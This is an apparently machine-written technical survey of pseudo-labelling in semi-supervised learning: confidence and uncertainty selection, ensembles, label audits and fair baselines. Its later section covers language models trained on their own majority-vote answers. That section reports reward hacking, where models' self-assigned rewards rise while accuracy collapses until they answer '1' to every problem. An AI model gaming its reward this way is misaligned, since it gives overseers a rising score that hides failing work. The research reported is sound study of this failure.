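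Adaptive thresholds also help little when some classes are much rarer than others. In a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class had 150 times as many images as its rarest, Nguyen found an error of 31.2 per cent for FixMatch and 29.5 per cent for FlexMatch. FixMatch's error fell to 22.3 per cent with an extra classifier that gives all classes equal importance.

Yao and colleagues replace the threshold with a weight, so that doubtful labels count for less instead of dropping out:

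w = 1 − H / log C

H is the entropy of the prediction and C is the number of classes. With two classes, a prediction of 0.99 and 0.01 has a weight of 0.92, while one of 0.55 and 0.45 has a weight of 0.007. Like a threshold, this weight gives a confident mistake full or nearly full influence.

### Selecting by uncertainty as well as confidence

*In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (Rizve, Duarte and colleagues, 2021) accepts a label only if the prediction is both confident and stable. The network processes each image ten times, with a different dropout pattern each time. The label's probability must be at least 0.7, and the standard deviation over the ten passes must be at most 0.05. For example, two photographs may both have an average "dog" probability of 0.85. The label is accepted for a photograph whose values all lie between 0.80 and 0.90, but rejected for one that gets 0.70 in half the passes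 and 1.00 in the others, because its standard deviation is 0.15.

An image that fails the test for a positive pseudo-label can still supply negative labels, which name classes it does not belong to. For example, if the probability of "truck" is below 0.05 and barely varies across predictions, the network learns that the image is not a truck.

Rizve and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10.

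| Version | 1,000 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 27.66% | 16.65% |
| Every pseudo-label accepted | 22.60% | 12.94% |
| Selection by confidence only | 16.50% | 10.02% |
| Selection by better-calibrated confidence | 13.68% | 8.09% |
| Full method without negative labels | 9.46% | 6.64% |
| Full method | 8.14% | 6.36% |

The uncertainty test accounts for much of the improvement because it raises the purity of the first round's pseudo-labels. With 1,000 true labels, purity was 72.0 per cent without selection, 77.4 per cent with the confidence threshold and 94.9 per cent with the uncertainty test added. The uncertainty test accepted 20,217 pseudo-labels in that round, a coverage of about 41 per cent.

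After ten rounds, coverage was 93 per cent and purity was 90.3 per cent. The training set then contained about 4,400 wrong labels, up from about 1,000 in the first round. The network still improved because the number of correct labels more than doubled.

The varied predictions all come from one network, so this test cannot detect a mistake that the network makes in every pass. The test also needs suitable thresholds, which Rizve and colleagues chose using 1,000 labelled validation images, as many as the smaller experiment used for training. However, they found that any uncertainty threshold below 0.1 gave similar results on CIFAR-10, and they reused the same threshold on other data sets.

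### A second network as a source of labels

When one network consistently gives an example the wrong label, a second network that makes different mistakes can supply the correct one. Dual Student applies this idea to two students, and Cross Labeling Supervision (CLS) combines it with FixMatch. In CLS, two networks start from different random initializations, and each learns from its own labels and the other's most confident ones. CLS also uses the weights described above and a negative label for the least likely class. The table shows how accuracy changed as Yao and colleagues added these parts.

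| Version | CIFAR-10, 40 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 400 labels | CIFAR-100, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 88.29% | 95.73% | 51.81% | 77.33% |
| With weights and negative labels | 90.24% | 96.02% | 53.42% | 78.31% |
| With a second network as well | 91.82% | 96.28% | 55.91% | 79.27% |

The second network added 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100 with the fewest labels, and less with more labels. The gain on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels is smaller than the 1.8-point standard deviation between runs. The two-network version also used about twice as much computation in this comparison.

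The two networks' pseudo-labels became more alike as training went on. Yao and colleagues point out that the networks' weights stayed far apart and that the networks continued to choose different negative labels. But two networks with different weights can still make the same wrong prediction, even if they disagree about which class is least likely.

*Syn2DRE* pairs two different architectures, one based on a graph of the words in a document and one on a transformer. Every six steps, each student learns from labels that the other architecture's teacher predicted with high certainty and its own teacher did not. Removing this exchange lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 79.93 to 79.79 on the development data and from 79.50 to 79.48 on the test data. Both drops are smaller than the variation between runs. The exchange therefore brought almost no measurable benefit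 here, although the second network it requires nearly doubles the memory needed.

### Pooling labels from different pretrained models

Models with different pretraining may differ in ways that are more useful to an ensemble. Zhang and colleagues combined CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. They fine-tuned each model on the labelled data in two ways, with LoRA and with AdaptFormer, which both train only a small number of weights.

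Each of the four resulting models casts one vote per image, and the vote shares form a soft pseudo-label, so three votes for "fox" and one for "dog" give 0.75 and 0.25. Votes worked better than averaged probabilities because some models were much more confident than others and would have dominated the average. The method accepts every image, so it needs no threshold. It trains the final model in a single round, starting again from the original pretrained weights.

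Zhang and colleagues compared this with older methods on six data sets, including textures, satellite photographs, eye scans and a counting task. They used two amounts of labelled data for each data set, which gave 12 settings. The table shows the accuracy averaged over these settings for each of the four combinations of pretrained model and adjustment method.

| Method | Lowest of the four | Highest of the four | Average |
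|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 51.6% | 56.0% | 54.7% |
| FixMatch | 47.6% | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| FlexMatch | 47.8% | 56.2% | 51.6% |
| SoftMatch, which weights labels by confidence | 48.5% | 59.7% | 53.7% |
| FineSSL, designed for pretrained models | 46.8% | 53.9% | 50.5% |
| Self-training on one model's labels | 52.5% | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Pooled labels, one pretrained model | 56.7% | 59.7% | 58.4% |
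| Pooled labels, both pretrained models | 60.5% | 61.5% | 61.1% |

On average, all four older methods did worse than training on the labelled images alone. Pooling raised the accuracy of self-training by 6.9 points, and more than half of that gain came from adjusting a single pretrained model in two ways. The full method used two pretrained models while its competitors used only one each, so some of its lead may come from the second model's knowledge rather than from combining votes.

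Pooling can also spread the errors of weaker models. On a task of estimating distances from a car, with ten labels per class, DINOv2 fine-tuned with LoRA reached 71.7 per cent accuracy when trained on the labelled images and 77.8 per cent after training on its own pseudo-labels. With the pooled pseudo-labels, it reached only 63.7 per cent. The other three models were 50 to 64 per cent accurate and could outvote the best one.

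In a test on textures with up to six sources of labels, the gains shrank as sources were added. Zhang and colleagues recommend using two to four sources.

### Training an ensemble to disagree

Instead of hoping that members differ, Odonnat, Feofanov and Redko (2023), in *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training*, train them to do so. Five linear classifiers sit on top of one network's features. Their loss rewards each for fitting the labelled examples and rewards all five for giving different predictions on the unlabelled ones. The reliability score for an example x is the average similarity between their outputs:

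s(x) = 1/(M(M − 1)) · Σ hₘ(x) · hₖ(x)

M is the number of classifiers, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different classifiers. Each product multiplies two lists of class probabilities entry by entry and adds the results. If two classifiers both give "dog" 0.9 and "fox" 0.1, the score is 0.82. If one of them instead gives "dog" 0.1 and "fox" 0.9, the score is 0.18.

Suppose all the labelled foxes have red fur and pointed ears. One classifier can recognise foxes by colour and another by ear shape, and both fit the labelled data. They disagree on a photograph of an Arctic fox, so its agreement score is low and it stays out of training.

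Odonnat and colleagues tested this on 13 data sets, using labelled examples that misrepresented the data. For each class, they favoured examples far from the centre along the main direction in which the class varies. When classifying mushrooms from 80 labelled examples, the supervised network was 69.5 per cent accurate, and self-training with an ordinary confidence threshold of 0.8 lowered this to 59.5 per cent. Using the new score in place of confidence gave 71.4 per cent. These are averages over nine runs and the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 7 to 10 points, but the method also raised accuracy from 66.1 to 77.4 per cent in recognising phishing websites.

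With that threshold, the score beat ordinary confidence on 8 of the 13 data sets. On one of the others, on dry bean types, it lowered accuracy from 65.6 to 61.6 per cent, below the supervised result of 64.6. When the labelled examples were a random sample, the score and ordinary confidence performed about equally well. The method is therefore most useful when there is reason to suspect that the labelled set is biased.

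The five classifiers all receive the same features, and training them does not change those features. If the network has not learned to represent ear shape, ear shape cannot cause the classifiers to disagree.

### How much independence do shared layers leave?

Sharing layers saves computation but limits how different the ensemble members can be. In multi-head co-training (2022), several classification heads on one shared network label examples for one another. Nguyen counts 3.7 million parameters for this method on a small network, compared with 1.4 million for the original.

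Nguyen's ensemble projectors share even more. A projector is a small network that turns features into a shorter list of numbers, which the method uses to measure how similar two images are. The method averages the outputs of several projectors that start from different random weights. Three projectors add only about 3 or 4 per cent to the number of parameters. The table shows how they affect the ImageNet accuracy of two existing methods that compare images this way, with 10 per cent of the labels.

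| Number of projectors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to CoMatch | 73.6% | 73.8% | 74.1% | 73.9% |
| Added to SimMatch | 74.4% | 74.8% | 75.3% | 75.2% |

Accuracy rises by 0.5 to 0.9 points and stops rising after three projectors. This is consistent with projectors adding little independent information when they share the same inputs, although gains would also shrink as independent members were added. Nguyen describes the improvements with pretrained networks as marginal. Measuring the projectors' independence would require counting how often they are wrong on the same labelled images, which accuracy does not show.

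### Separating the head that labels from the head that learns

Some wrong pseudo-labels will pass any selection rule. Mixup and a minimum number of true labels per batch make the student less likely to fit these errors closely. Debiased self-training instead avoids using wrong pseudo-labels to train the part of the network that generates the next pseudo-labels.

The network has two classification heads that share features. The main head trains only on true labels and produces the pseudo-labels. The second head trains only on those pseudo-labels. Both heads influence the shared features during training, so the unlabelled images still improve those features. The second head is not needed after training.

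A further step guards against an unlucky choice of labelled examples. An extra head learns to classify the labelled images correctly while disagreeing with as many pseudo-labels as possible on the unlabelled ones. The network then adjusts its features to make such disagreement difficult, which moves unlabelled images away from the decision boundary.

Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 6.3 per cent over the best earlier methods on standard benchmarks, and 18.9 per cent over FixMatch on 13 varied tasks. These figures have different baselines, so they can't be used to compare how well the method works on the two sets of tasks. It is also unclear from the abstract and introduction whether the figures are percentage points or relative gains. From a baseline accuracy of 60 per cent, a gain of 18.9 percentage points would give 78.9 per cent, while a relative gain of 18.9 per cent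 would give 71.3 per cent.

*Dual Classification Head Self-training Network for Cross-scene Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025) describes the separation as preventing errors from spreading directly to the main head. Wrong pseudo-labels can still affect the main head indirectly, because they change the shared features it uses. With very few true labels, the main head may also be wrong from the start.

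### Restarting from fresh weights

Restarting the network with new random weights each round removes the lead in score that a wrong label builds up over many updates. In *Curriculum Labeling*, Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues (2021) do this and also add pseudo-labels gradually. They credit mainly these two steps for their 94.91 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, but that figure does not show how much each step contributed.

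A restart does not remove wrong labels from the training set, so the new network can learn the old network's mistakes. Rizve and colleagues therefore also discard all pseudo-labels after each round and generate new ones. The new labels still come from a network trained on the old ones, and each round requires a full training run.

### A random audit of accepted labels

An audit can detect confirmation bias by comparing a random sample of accepted pseudo-labels with labels from people, who should not see the model's answers first. Agreement and training loss cannot reveal it, because agreement only compares predictions with each other and the loss only compares them with the pseudo-labels.

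Suppose an audit of 200 accepted labels finds 20 wrong. The estimated error rate is 10 per cent, and the purity is 90 per cent. The Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for an error rate p in a sample of n:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For this audit, the interval runs from about 7 to 15 per cent. If the method accepted 40,000 labels, the best estimate is that 4,000 are wrong, with a plausible range of about 2,600 to 6,000. The table shows how the interval narrows when larger audits also find a tenth of the labels wrong.

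| Labels checked | Wrong | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4.3–21.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5–17.4% |
| 200 | 20 | 6.6–14.9% |
| 800 | 80 | 8.1–12.3% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval for the error rate takes about four times as many audited labels. If an audit finds no mistakes in 200 labels, the true error rate could still be about 1.5 per cent, or 600 labels out of 40,000.

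The sample used to estimate the purity of the pseudo-labels has to come from all accepted labels. Checking only the most confident ones would overstate purity, and checking only doubtful ones would understate it.

### Purity by class and shared failures

A low overall error rate can hide a class with mostly wrong labels, as it did for mixed clouds in the sky photographs. A simple random sample contains few examples of a rare class, so it is better to check a fixed number from each predicted class and then weight the results by each class's share of the accepted labels. Suppose 90 per cent of the accepted labels are "dog" and 10 per cent are "fox", and an audit of 100 from each finds 4 wrong "dog" labels and 40 wrong "fox" labels. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.6 per cent, even though 40 per cent of the "fox" labels are wrong.

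Repeating this check after each round can show whether training is entrenching errors, but small changes are hard to detect when each round uses a separate sample. If one audit finds 20 mistakes in 200 pseudo-labels and the next finds 30 in 200, the difference could easily be chance. A more precise approach is to hide some labelled examples in the unlabelled pool and let the method treat them like any others. Comparing their pseudo-labels with their true labels then gives the purity for each class in every round, on the same examples and without further annotation.

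Held-out labels can also show how often the members of an ensemble fail together. Suppose two classifiers for a two-class task are tested on 400 examples. One is wrong on 60, the other on 64, and both are wrong on 36. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10. The classifiers agree on 348 examples and are right on 312 of those, or 89.7 per cent. With independent errors, 96.7 per cent of their shared labels would be right. This comparison shows whether a second model is worth adding, provided that neither model has trained on the 400 examples.

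### Comparing with a strong supervised baseline

Accurate pseudo-labels are useful only if they make the final model better than one trained on the true labels alone. For a fair comparison, the supervised model needs the same architecture, pretraining, image augmentation and tuning effort as the semi-supervised model. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, supervised training with heavy augmentation reached 87.36 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, while Lee's pseudo-labelling without it reached 84.62 per cent. Against a weaker supervised baseline, the same pseudo-labelling result could have looked like an improvement.

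Zhang and colleagues directly tested whether unlabelled data can make a good model worse. They fine-tuned DINOv2 on labelled images, then continued training it with SoftMatch, which added unlabelled images. Accuracy fell on all three tasks, from 68.4 to 63.5 per cent on textures, from 44.9 to 43.9 on eye scans and from 54.0 to 50.1 on distances.

Such comparisons also depend on how researchers choose settings. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), Oliver, Odena and colleagues pointed out that tuning on more labelled data than a real user would have makes results look better than they would be in practice. But accuracy measured on a realistically small validation set is too noisy to choose settings reliably. For a model that is 90 per cent accurate, measuring accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 labels. If someone tries 20 settings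 that all give 90 per cent accuracy, using 100 validation examples for each and with independent sampling errors, the best will appear nearly 96 per cent accurate.

Zhang and colleagues choose settings without labels by ranking each one on seven measures, such as how well the model's features form clusters, and taking the setting with the best average rank. On average, the chosen setting was 2.6 points less accurate than the best available one, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice. Combining the measures added little, since several of them used alone chose settings only 2.8 to 2.9 points below the best. The measures can help to rank settings, but they cannot show whether the images in a well-formed cluster labelled "dog" are actually of dogs.

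Some published results also do not show the kind of decline in accuracy that confirmation bias causes. Nguyen follows FlexMatch in reporting the lowest error among all checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. If the error falls to 8 per cent and later rises to 12, the reported error is 8 per cent. A user with too few labels to compare checkpoints cannot tell which is best, so the error at a stopping point fixed in advance is more informative.

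Differences between implementations can be as large as the effects under study. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and the same network design, Rizve and colleagues reported an error of 6.42 per cent for their method, while Yao and colleagues measured 10.41 per cent for the same method. Results also depend on which images are labelled. With four labels per class, Chen and colleagues found that a different sample could dramatically change accuracy on a class such as cattle. A fair test therefore repeats the whole comparison with several labelled samples.

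### When does an audit pay?

Using labels for an audit leaves fewer for training, which matters less when there are already many. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, going from 40 to 250 labels raised FixMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.6 points, while going from 250 to 4,000 raised it by only 0.9. Someone with 40 labels would probably gain more by training on another 200 than by using them for an audit, whereas someone with 4,000 can set aside 200 with little loss of accuracy.

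An audit of 200 labels is equally precise for 40,000 accepted labels and for 4 million, so a larger pool needs proportionally less auditing. An audit is also more valuable when the unlabelled data come from a new source, when mistakes in one class have serious consequences, or when the result will decide whether to run another expensive round.

Audited labels can be added to the training set after the audit, so much of the labelling effort also benefits training. They can't be used to measure the purity of later rounds after that, so each new audit needs a fresh sample. The final model also needs a separate test set that is never used for training.

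A small first audit is sometimes enough to reject a batch. If 12 of 30 labels are wrong, the 95 per cent interval for the error rate is about 25 to 58 per cent, and there is no need to check another 170. If none of the 30 is wrong, the true error rate could still be close to 10 per cent, so accepting the batch may require a larger sample.

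## What happens when language models train on their own majority answers?

A language model can make pseudo-labels for unlabelled questions by answering each one several times and taking the most common answer as correct. Training on these labels often raises accuracy at first, sometimes by more than 30 points. With many training questions or long training, accuracy can then collapse, even though the model's answers agree with each other more than ever.

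### Repeated samples as an ensemble

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and chooses each at random according to its probabilities. Asking the same question again can therefore produce different reasoning and a different final answer. The method has three steps:

1. Sample several solutions to a question.
2. Take the most common final answer as the pseudo-label.
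3. Fine-tune the model on the solutions that reach this answer. Alternatively, use reinforcement learning, which gives these solutions a reward of 1 and all others 0, and makes rewarded solutions more likely.

The samples form an ensemble, but they all come from one model answering one question, so they share far more errors than answers from separate models do. Drawing more samples identifies the model's most probable answer more reliably, which helps only if that answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, for questions with two possible answers, the majority of a very large sample is right if a single sample is right more than half the time, and wrong if it is right less than half the time. If the model gets such a question right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 65 per cent of the time with three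 samples, 73 per cent with nine samples and about 95 per cent with 65 samples.

Voting helps more on some tasks than others. It raised a model's accuracy on school maths problems from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022). When Khanbayov and Kurban asked three vision-language models about charts, a vote over eight samples for the same image changed accuracy by only −0.8 to +1.3 points. A vote over eight redrawings of the chart added 5.5 to 6.1 points, because redrawing changed some of the conditions that caused the errors.

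### A wrong majority among eight samples

Suppose the correct answer to a maths problem is 12, and eight samples give 15, 15, 15, 12, 12, 7, 9 and 20. The pseudo-label is 15, the most common answer, so solutions that reach 15 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts the group's average reward, here 3/8, from each reward. The solutions that reach 15 end up with +0.625, and the other five with −0.375. Training makes the two correct solutions less likely, along with the solutions that reach 7, 9 and 20.

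The table continues this example, assuming that each round triples the odds of 15 and leaves the proportions among the other answers unchanged.

| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 15, which is also the average reward | 38% | 64% | 84% | 94% |
| Probability of 12, which is the true accuracy | 25% | 14% | 6% | 2% |
| Chance that none of eight new samples is correct | 10% | 29% | 60% | 83% |

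The reward rises while accuracy falls. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the general result that rewarding the most probable answer drives its probability towards 1, whether or not it is right. Once the correct answer no longer appears among the samples, as in the last row of the table, a repair that only chooses among them cannot recover it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which a corrupted consensus reinforces wrong answers, and argues that most proposed repairs overlook how the pseudo-labels get worse during training.

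### From fine-tuning to majority-vote rewards

Huang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each training question from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the model on every solution that reached the majority answer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 74.4 to 82.1 per cent, using majority voting both before and after fine-tuning. It also rose by 4 to 5 points on three tests of reading, science knowledge and logical inference.

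There was no agreement threshold, but questions with more agreement still counted for more in training. A question on which 30 of 32 solutions agreed contributed 30 training examples, while one on which six agreed contributed six. Majorities with more support were also more often right, so the share of training examples with wrong answers was smaller than the share of questions whose majority answer was wrong.

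In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. They rewarded it for matching its own majority answer, which they updated throughout training. For each question, the model wrote 64 solutions for the vote, and training used 32 of them. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were correct before and after training. AIME and AMC are school mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

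| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the rise from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent means about eight more correct answers. The gains also carried over to benchmarks that the model had not trained on. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as fast as when it trained on the true answers. On AMC, the accuracy of the smallest model's single answers ended more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote, so the model did more than copy its first pseudo-labels.

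Some of this improvement probably has little to do with mathematics, so a large gain does not prove that the pseudo-labels were right. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9 per cent of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3 per cent of the medium ones. A model that does worse on easier problems may be failing for other reasons, such as running out of space or giving answers in a form the marking program cannot read. After training, it solved 71.2 per cent of the easiest problems, and its average solution to them shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) also cites a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues in which even random rewards helped some models.

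### Why wrong majorities did less harm than expected

At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right on only 37 per cent of questions, yet 92 per cent of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". When the pseudo-label is wrong, a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0.

This works best when wrong answers are scattered. Suppose eight samples give 15 twice and six other wrong answers once each. The two answers of 15 are wrongly rewarded, but the other six correctly get a reward of zero, so 75 per cent of the rewards are correct. In the earlier example, where two samples were right and three agreed on 15, only three of the eight rewards were correct. The AIME answers were widely scattered, with the most common one making up 16.6 per cent of the total.

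The 92 per cent figure overstates the quality of the training signal. In the scattered example, the average reward is 0.25, so the two solutions that reach 15 get +0.75 each and the other six get −0.25 each. The positive and negative amounts each total 1.5 in size, so half of the total adjustment reinforces a wrong answer, even though three quarters of the rewards are correct. Scattered answers may help more because no wrong answer has a large lead, so the correct one can still become the most common as the model improves on other questions.

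Results on GPQA support the idea that training on majority answers works better when wrong answers are scattered. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so wrong answers can scatter across only three of them, and all six models in the main experiment improved least on it. But GPQA also relies more on scientific knowledge, which a model cannot gain by voting on its own answers.

A model's reasoning can improve even while it trains on wrong majority answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that training on small sets can avoid collapse even when every initial majority is wrong. They recommend majority-vote rewards for small, specialised sets of questions, but not as a general replacement for true answers.

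### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) followed the same kind of training for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of problems, with 32 solutions per problem, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

On two of the training sets, 12,000 problems from MATH and 919 old AIME problems, training on majority-vote rewards matched the best accuracy reached with true answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy roughly doubled, peaking after about 400 to 600 training steps at about 75 per cent of the final accuracy with true answers. It then fell sharply, while accuracy with true answers kept improving slowly. The decline began as the self-assigned reward suddenly rose. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by the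 number 1.

If the model outputs 1 in every sample for every problem, every sample matches the majority and earns the full reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. The model also collapsed on MATH when training went beyond two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed on DAPO too, but stayed stable on MATH.

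*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes the same collapse in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Its average training reward rose from 1.35 to almost 2.00, while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent. By the end, the model answered 1 to nearly every problem, which was correct for about 2.4 per cent of them.

Models fail at different points. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable on mathematics under majority-vote rewards, but every other combination of model and subject showed some failure during long training. He et al. tested several rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence. Performance rose and then fell with all of them, and the timing depended more on the starting model than on the technical settings.

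### Why more training questions can cause a collapse

He et al. found that training was stable with up to 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. This is surprising because more data usually makes training safer. The eight-sample example shows how a model settles on its own majority answer to one question, but it cannot explain why the model would end up giving the same answer to every question.

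Ding explains it with a model in which each question has two possible answers. Let p be the probability of one of them. With three samples per question, training on that question alone changes its log-odds, on average, in proportion to:

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

At p = 0.6, F is +0.048, and at p = 0.4, it is −0.048, so each question moves towards its current majority. But all questions also share the network's weights. Some of these weights may favour one answer everywhere, such as the number 1. This creates a race:

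1. With N questions, each gets only 1/N of the updates, so it settles on its own answer more slowly as N grows.
2. The shared preference receives updates from every question, so its speed does not depend on N.
3. While p is between 0.21 and 0.79, a small shared push grows, because each question that it moves adds to it.
4. With more questions, this undecided period lasts longer, and the shared preference has more time to take over.

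Simulations of the model put the critical number of questions at about:

N = 2.6 / (λ² · ln(0.096 / F))

Here λ is how strongly the shared preference affects each question, and F is the starting value for the majority answer. If λ is 0.1 and the majority answer starts with a probability of 0.62, the collapse begins at about 500 questions. At a starting probability of 0.73, it begins at about 4,500. Above 0.79, the collapse never happens in this simple model, which fits He and colleagues' finding that models that start out less certain fare worse.

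Ding also tested the idea on a small transformer. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse, and putting it back caused collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory can't yet be used in practice to warn of collapse, because predictions based on the network before training were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, it soon settled on a fixed answer to almost every question because agreement was rewarded, but the answers differed between questions. Accuracy stayed high, although using few questions does not make the answers right. Once all samples for a question agreed, their rewards no longer differed, so training had almost nothing left to change.

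### Fine-tuning on redrawn charts

Khanbayov and Kurban trained a chart-reading model on its own majority answers, and it lost accuracy, though they did not use this kind of long reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for three passes on 250 questions about bar, grouped bar, stacked bar, line and scatter charts. They then tested it on 100 questions about chart types it had not trained on: pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes.

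They ran this five times, with three random seeds on one generated data set and one seed on each of two others. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for single drawings and for the majority over eight redrawings.

| Run | Trained types, single | Trained types, majority | Held-out types, single | Held-out types, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data set A, seed 1 | −3.8 | −6.4 | −18.8 | −27.2 |
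| Data set A, seed 2 | +0.6 | −4.4 | −10.5 | −18.8 |
| Data set A, seed 3 | +1.0 | −3.6 | −8.4 | −10.4 |
| Data set B | −11.4 | −21.2 | −12.8 | −24.0 |
| Data set C | −5.1 | −10.4 | −12.1 | −18.5 |

Majority accuracy fell more than single-drawing accuracy in every run and on both groups of charts. We would expect this if training made the eight answers more alike, because a vote among identical answers is no more accurate than any one of them. On the held-out types, agreement rose in every run while accuracy fell.

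Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the loss to the training objective, which rewards consistency even where the majority is wrong. The results on scatter plots only partly fit this explanation. The model initially got 20 to 32 per cent of scatter plots right. This fell to between 0 and 6 per cent on data sets B and C, but hardly changed in the three runs on data set A. Some of the loss may also come from fine-tuning on 250 similar questions, which could harm performance on other charts even if the pseudo-labels were correct. Repeating the runs with correct answers as labels would separate the two effects.

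The paper notes that its experiments used one model, one chart generator and one fine-tuning set-up, and did not test real charts. It describes the direction of the change as reliable but not its size, which varied widely between runs.

They contrast their result with *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2025), which reported gains from a similar method on natural images and documents. In that paper, the model SmolVLM2-2.2B reads 16 altered versions of each image and question. The method averages the resulting probabilities for each next token to produce one answer, fine-tunes the model on that answer, and repeats. It restores the original weights before the next question.

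| Benchmark | Original model | Averaging only | Averaging and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 74.2 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| OCRBench | 72.9 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
| OCRVQA | 0.0 | 12.6 | 13.8 |
| GQA | 0.0 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| TextVQA | 73.2 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| AI2D | 68.5 | 69.6 | 67.4 |
| MME-RealWorld | 27.8 | 31.9 | 31.4 |
| AMBER | 68.7 | 75.9 | 72.8 |
| COCO captions | 9.1 | 16.9 | 35.9 |
| Average | 43.8 | 48.3 | 50.3 |

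The average rose by 6.5 points, but scores rose on six benchmarks and fell on three. More than 90 per cent of the total gain came from OCRVQA, GQA and COCO, where the original model scored 0, 0 and 9.1. Scores of zero on ordinary questions about images suggest the model was answering in the wrong form, which consensus training could correct. Compared with averaging alone, fine-tuning raised four scores and lowered five.

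The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kaya and colleagues found their clearest gains where the model started near zero, and they note that fine-tuning can damage skills that are already strong. Their method also restores the weights after each question, so a wrong pseudo-label affects only that question. Khanbayov and Kurban's model carried what it had learned from 250 questions to all later ones. The models, image changes and ways of combining answers also differed, so Khanbayov and Kurban do not present their experiment as a failed replication.

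### Fixes that only reshape the vote

Many fixes use no information beyond the model's own outputs. They change which pseudo-labels count, or how training uses them.

The simplest safeguard is to filter by agreement. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if its share of the samples is high and well above the runner-up's. Otherwise it rewards no answer and learns only from negative labels. One reason for this caution is that a popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), divides rewards by their standard deviation. If a share f of the samples matches the majority answer, each of them gets a boost of √((1 − f)/f). Each matching sample therefore gets a larger boost when fewer samples agree: 1.73 when two of eight match, compared with 0.58 when six do.

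Shafayat and colleagues filtered out whole problems, training only on the third of DAPO where the model's answers agreed most. Accuracy did not collapse during three passes through this subset, and it came close to the accuracy reached by training with true answers on all of DAPO. The average reward soon settled at around 0.9, which left the model little to gain by making its answers more alike. Shafayat and colleagues warn that longer training could still cause a collapse.

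They also tried fixed pseudo-labels, which the original model produces once before training. Training on these was much more stable than continually updating the labels, and about as accurate. Zuo and colleagues credit continual updating for much of their method's success, but this comparison showed no clear benefit from it. Fixed labels stop the majority vote from drifting towards one answer for every problem, but they don't correct the original model's mistakes.

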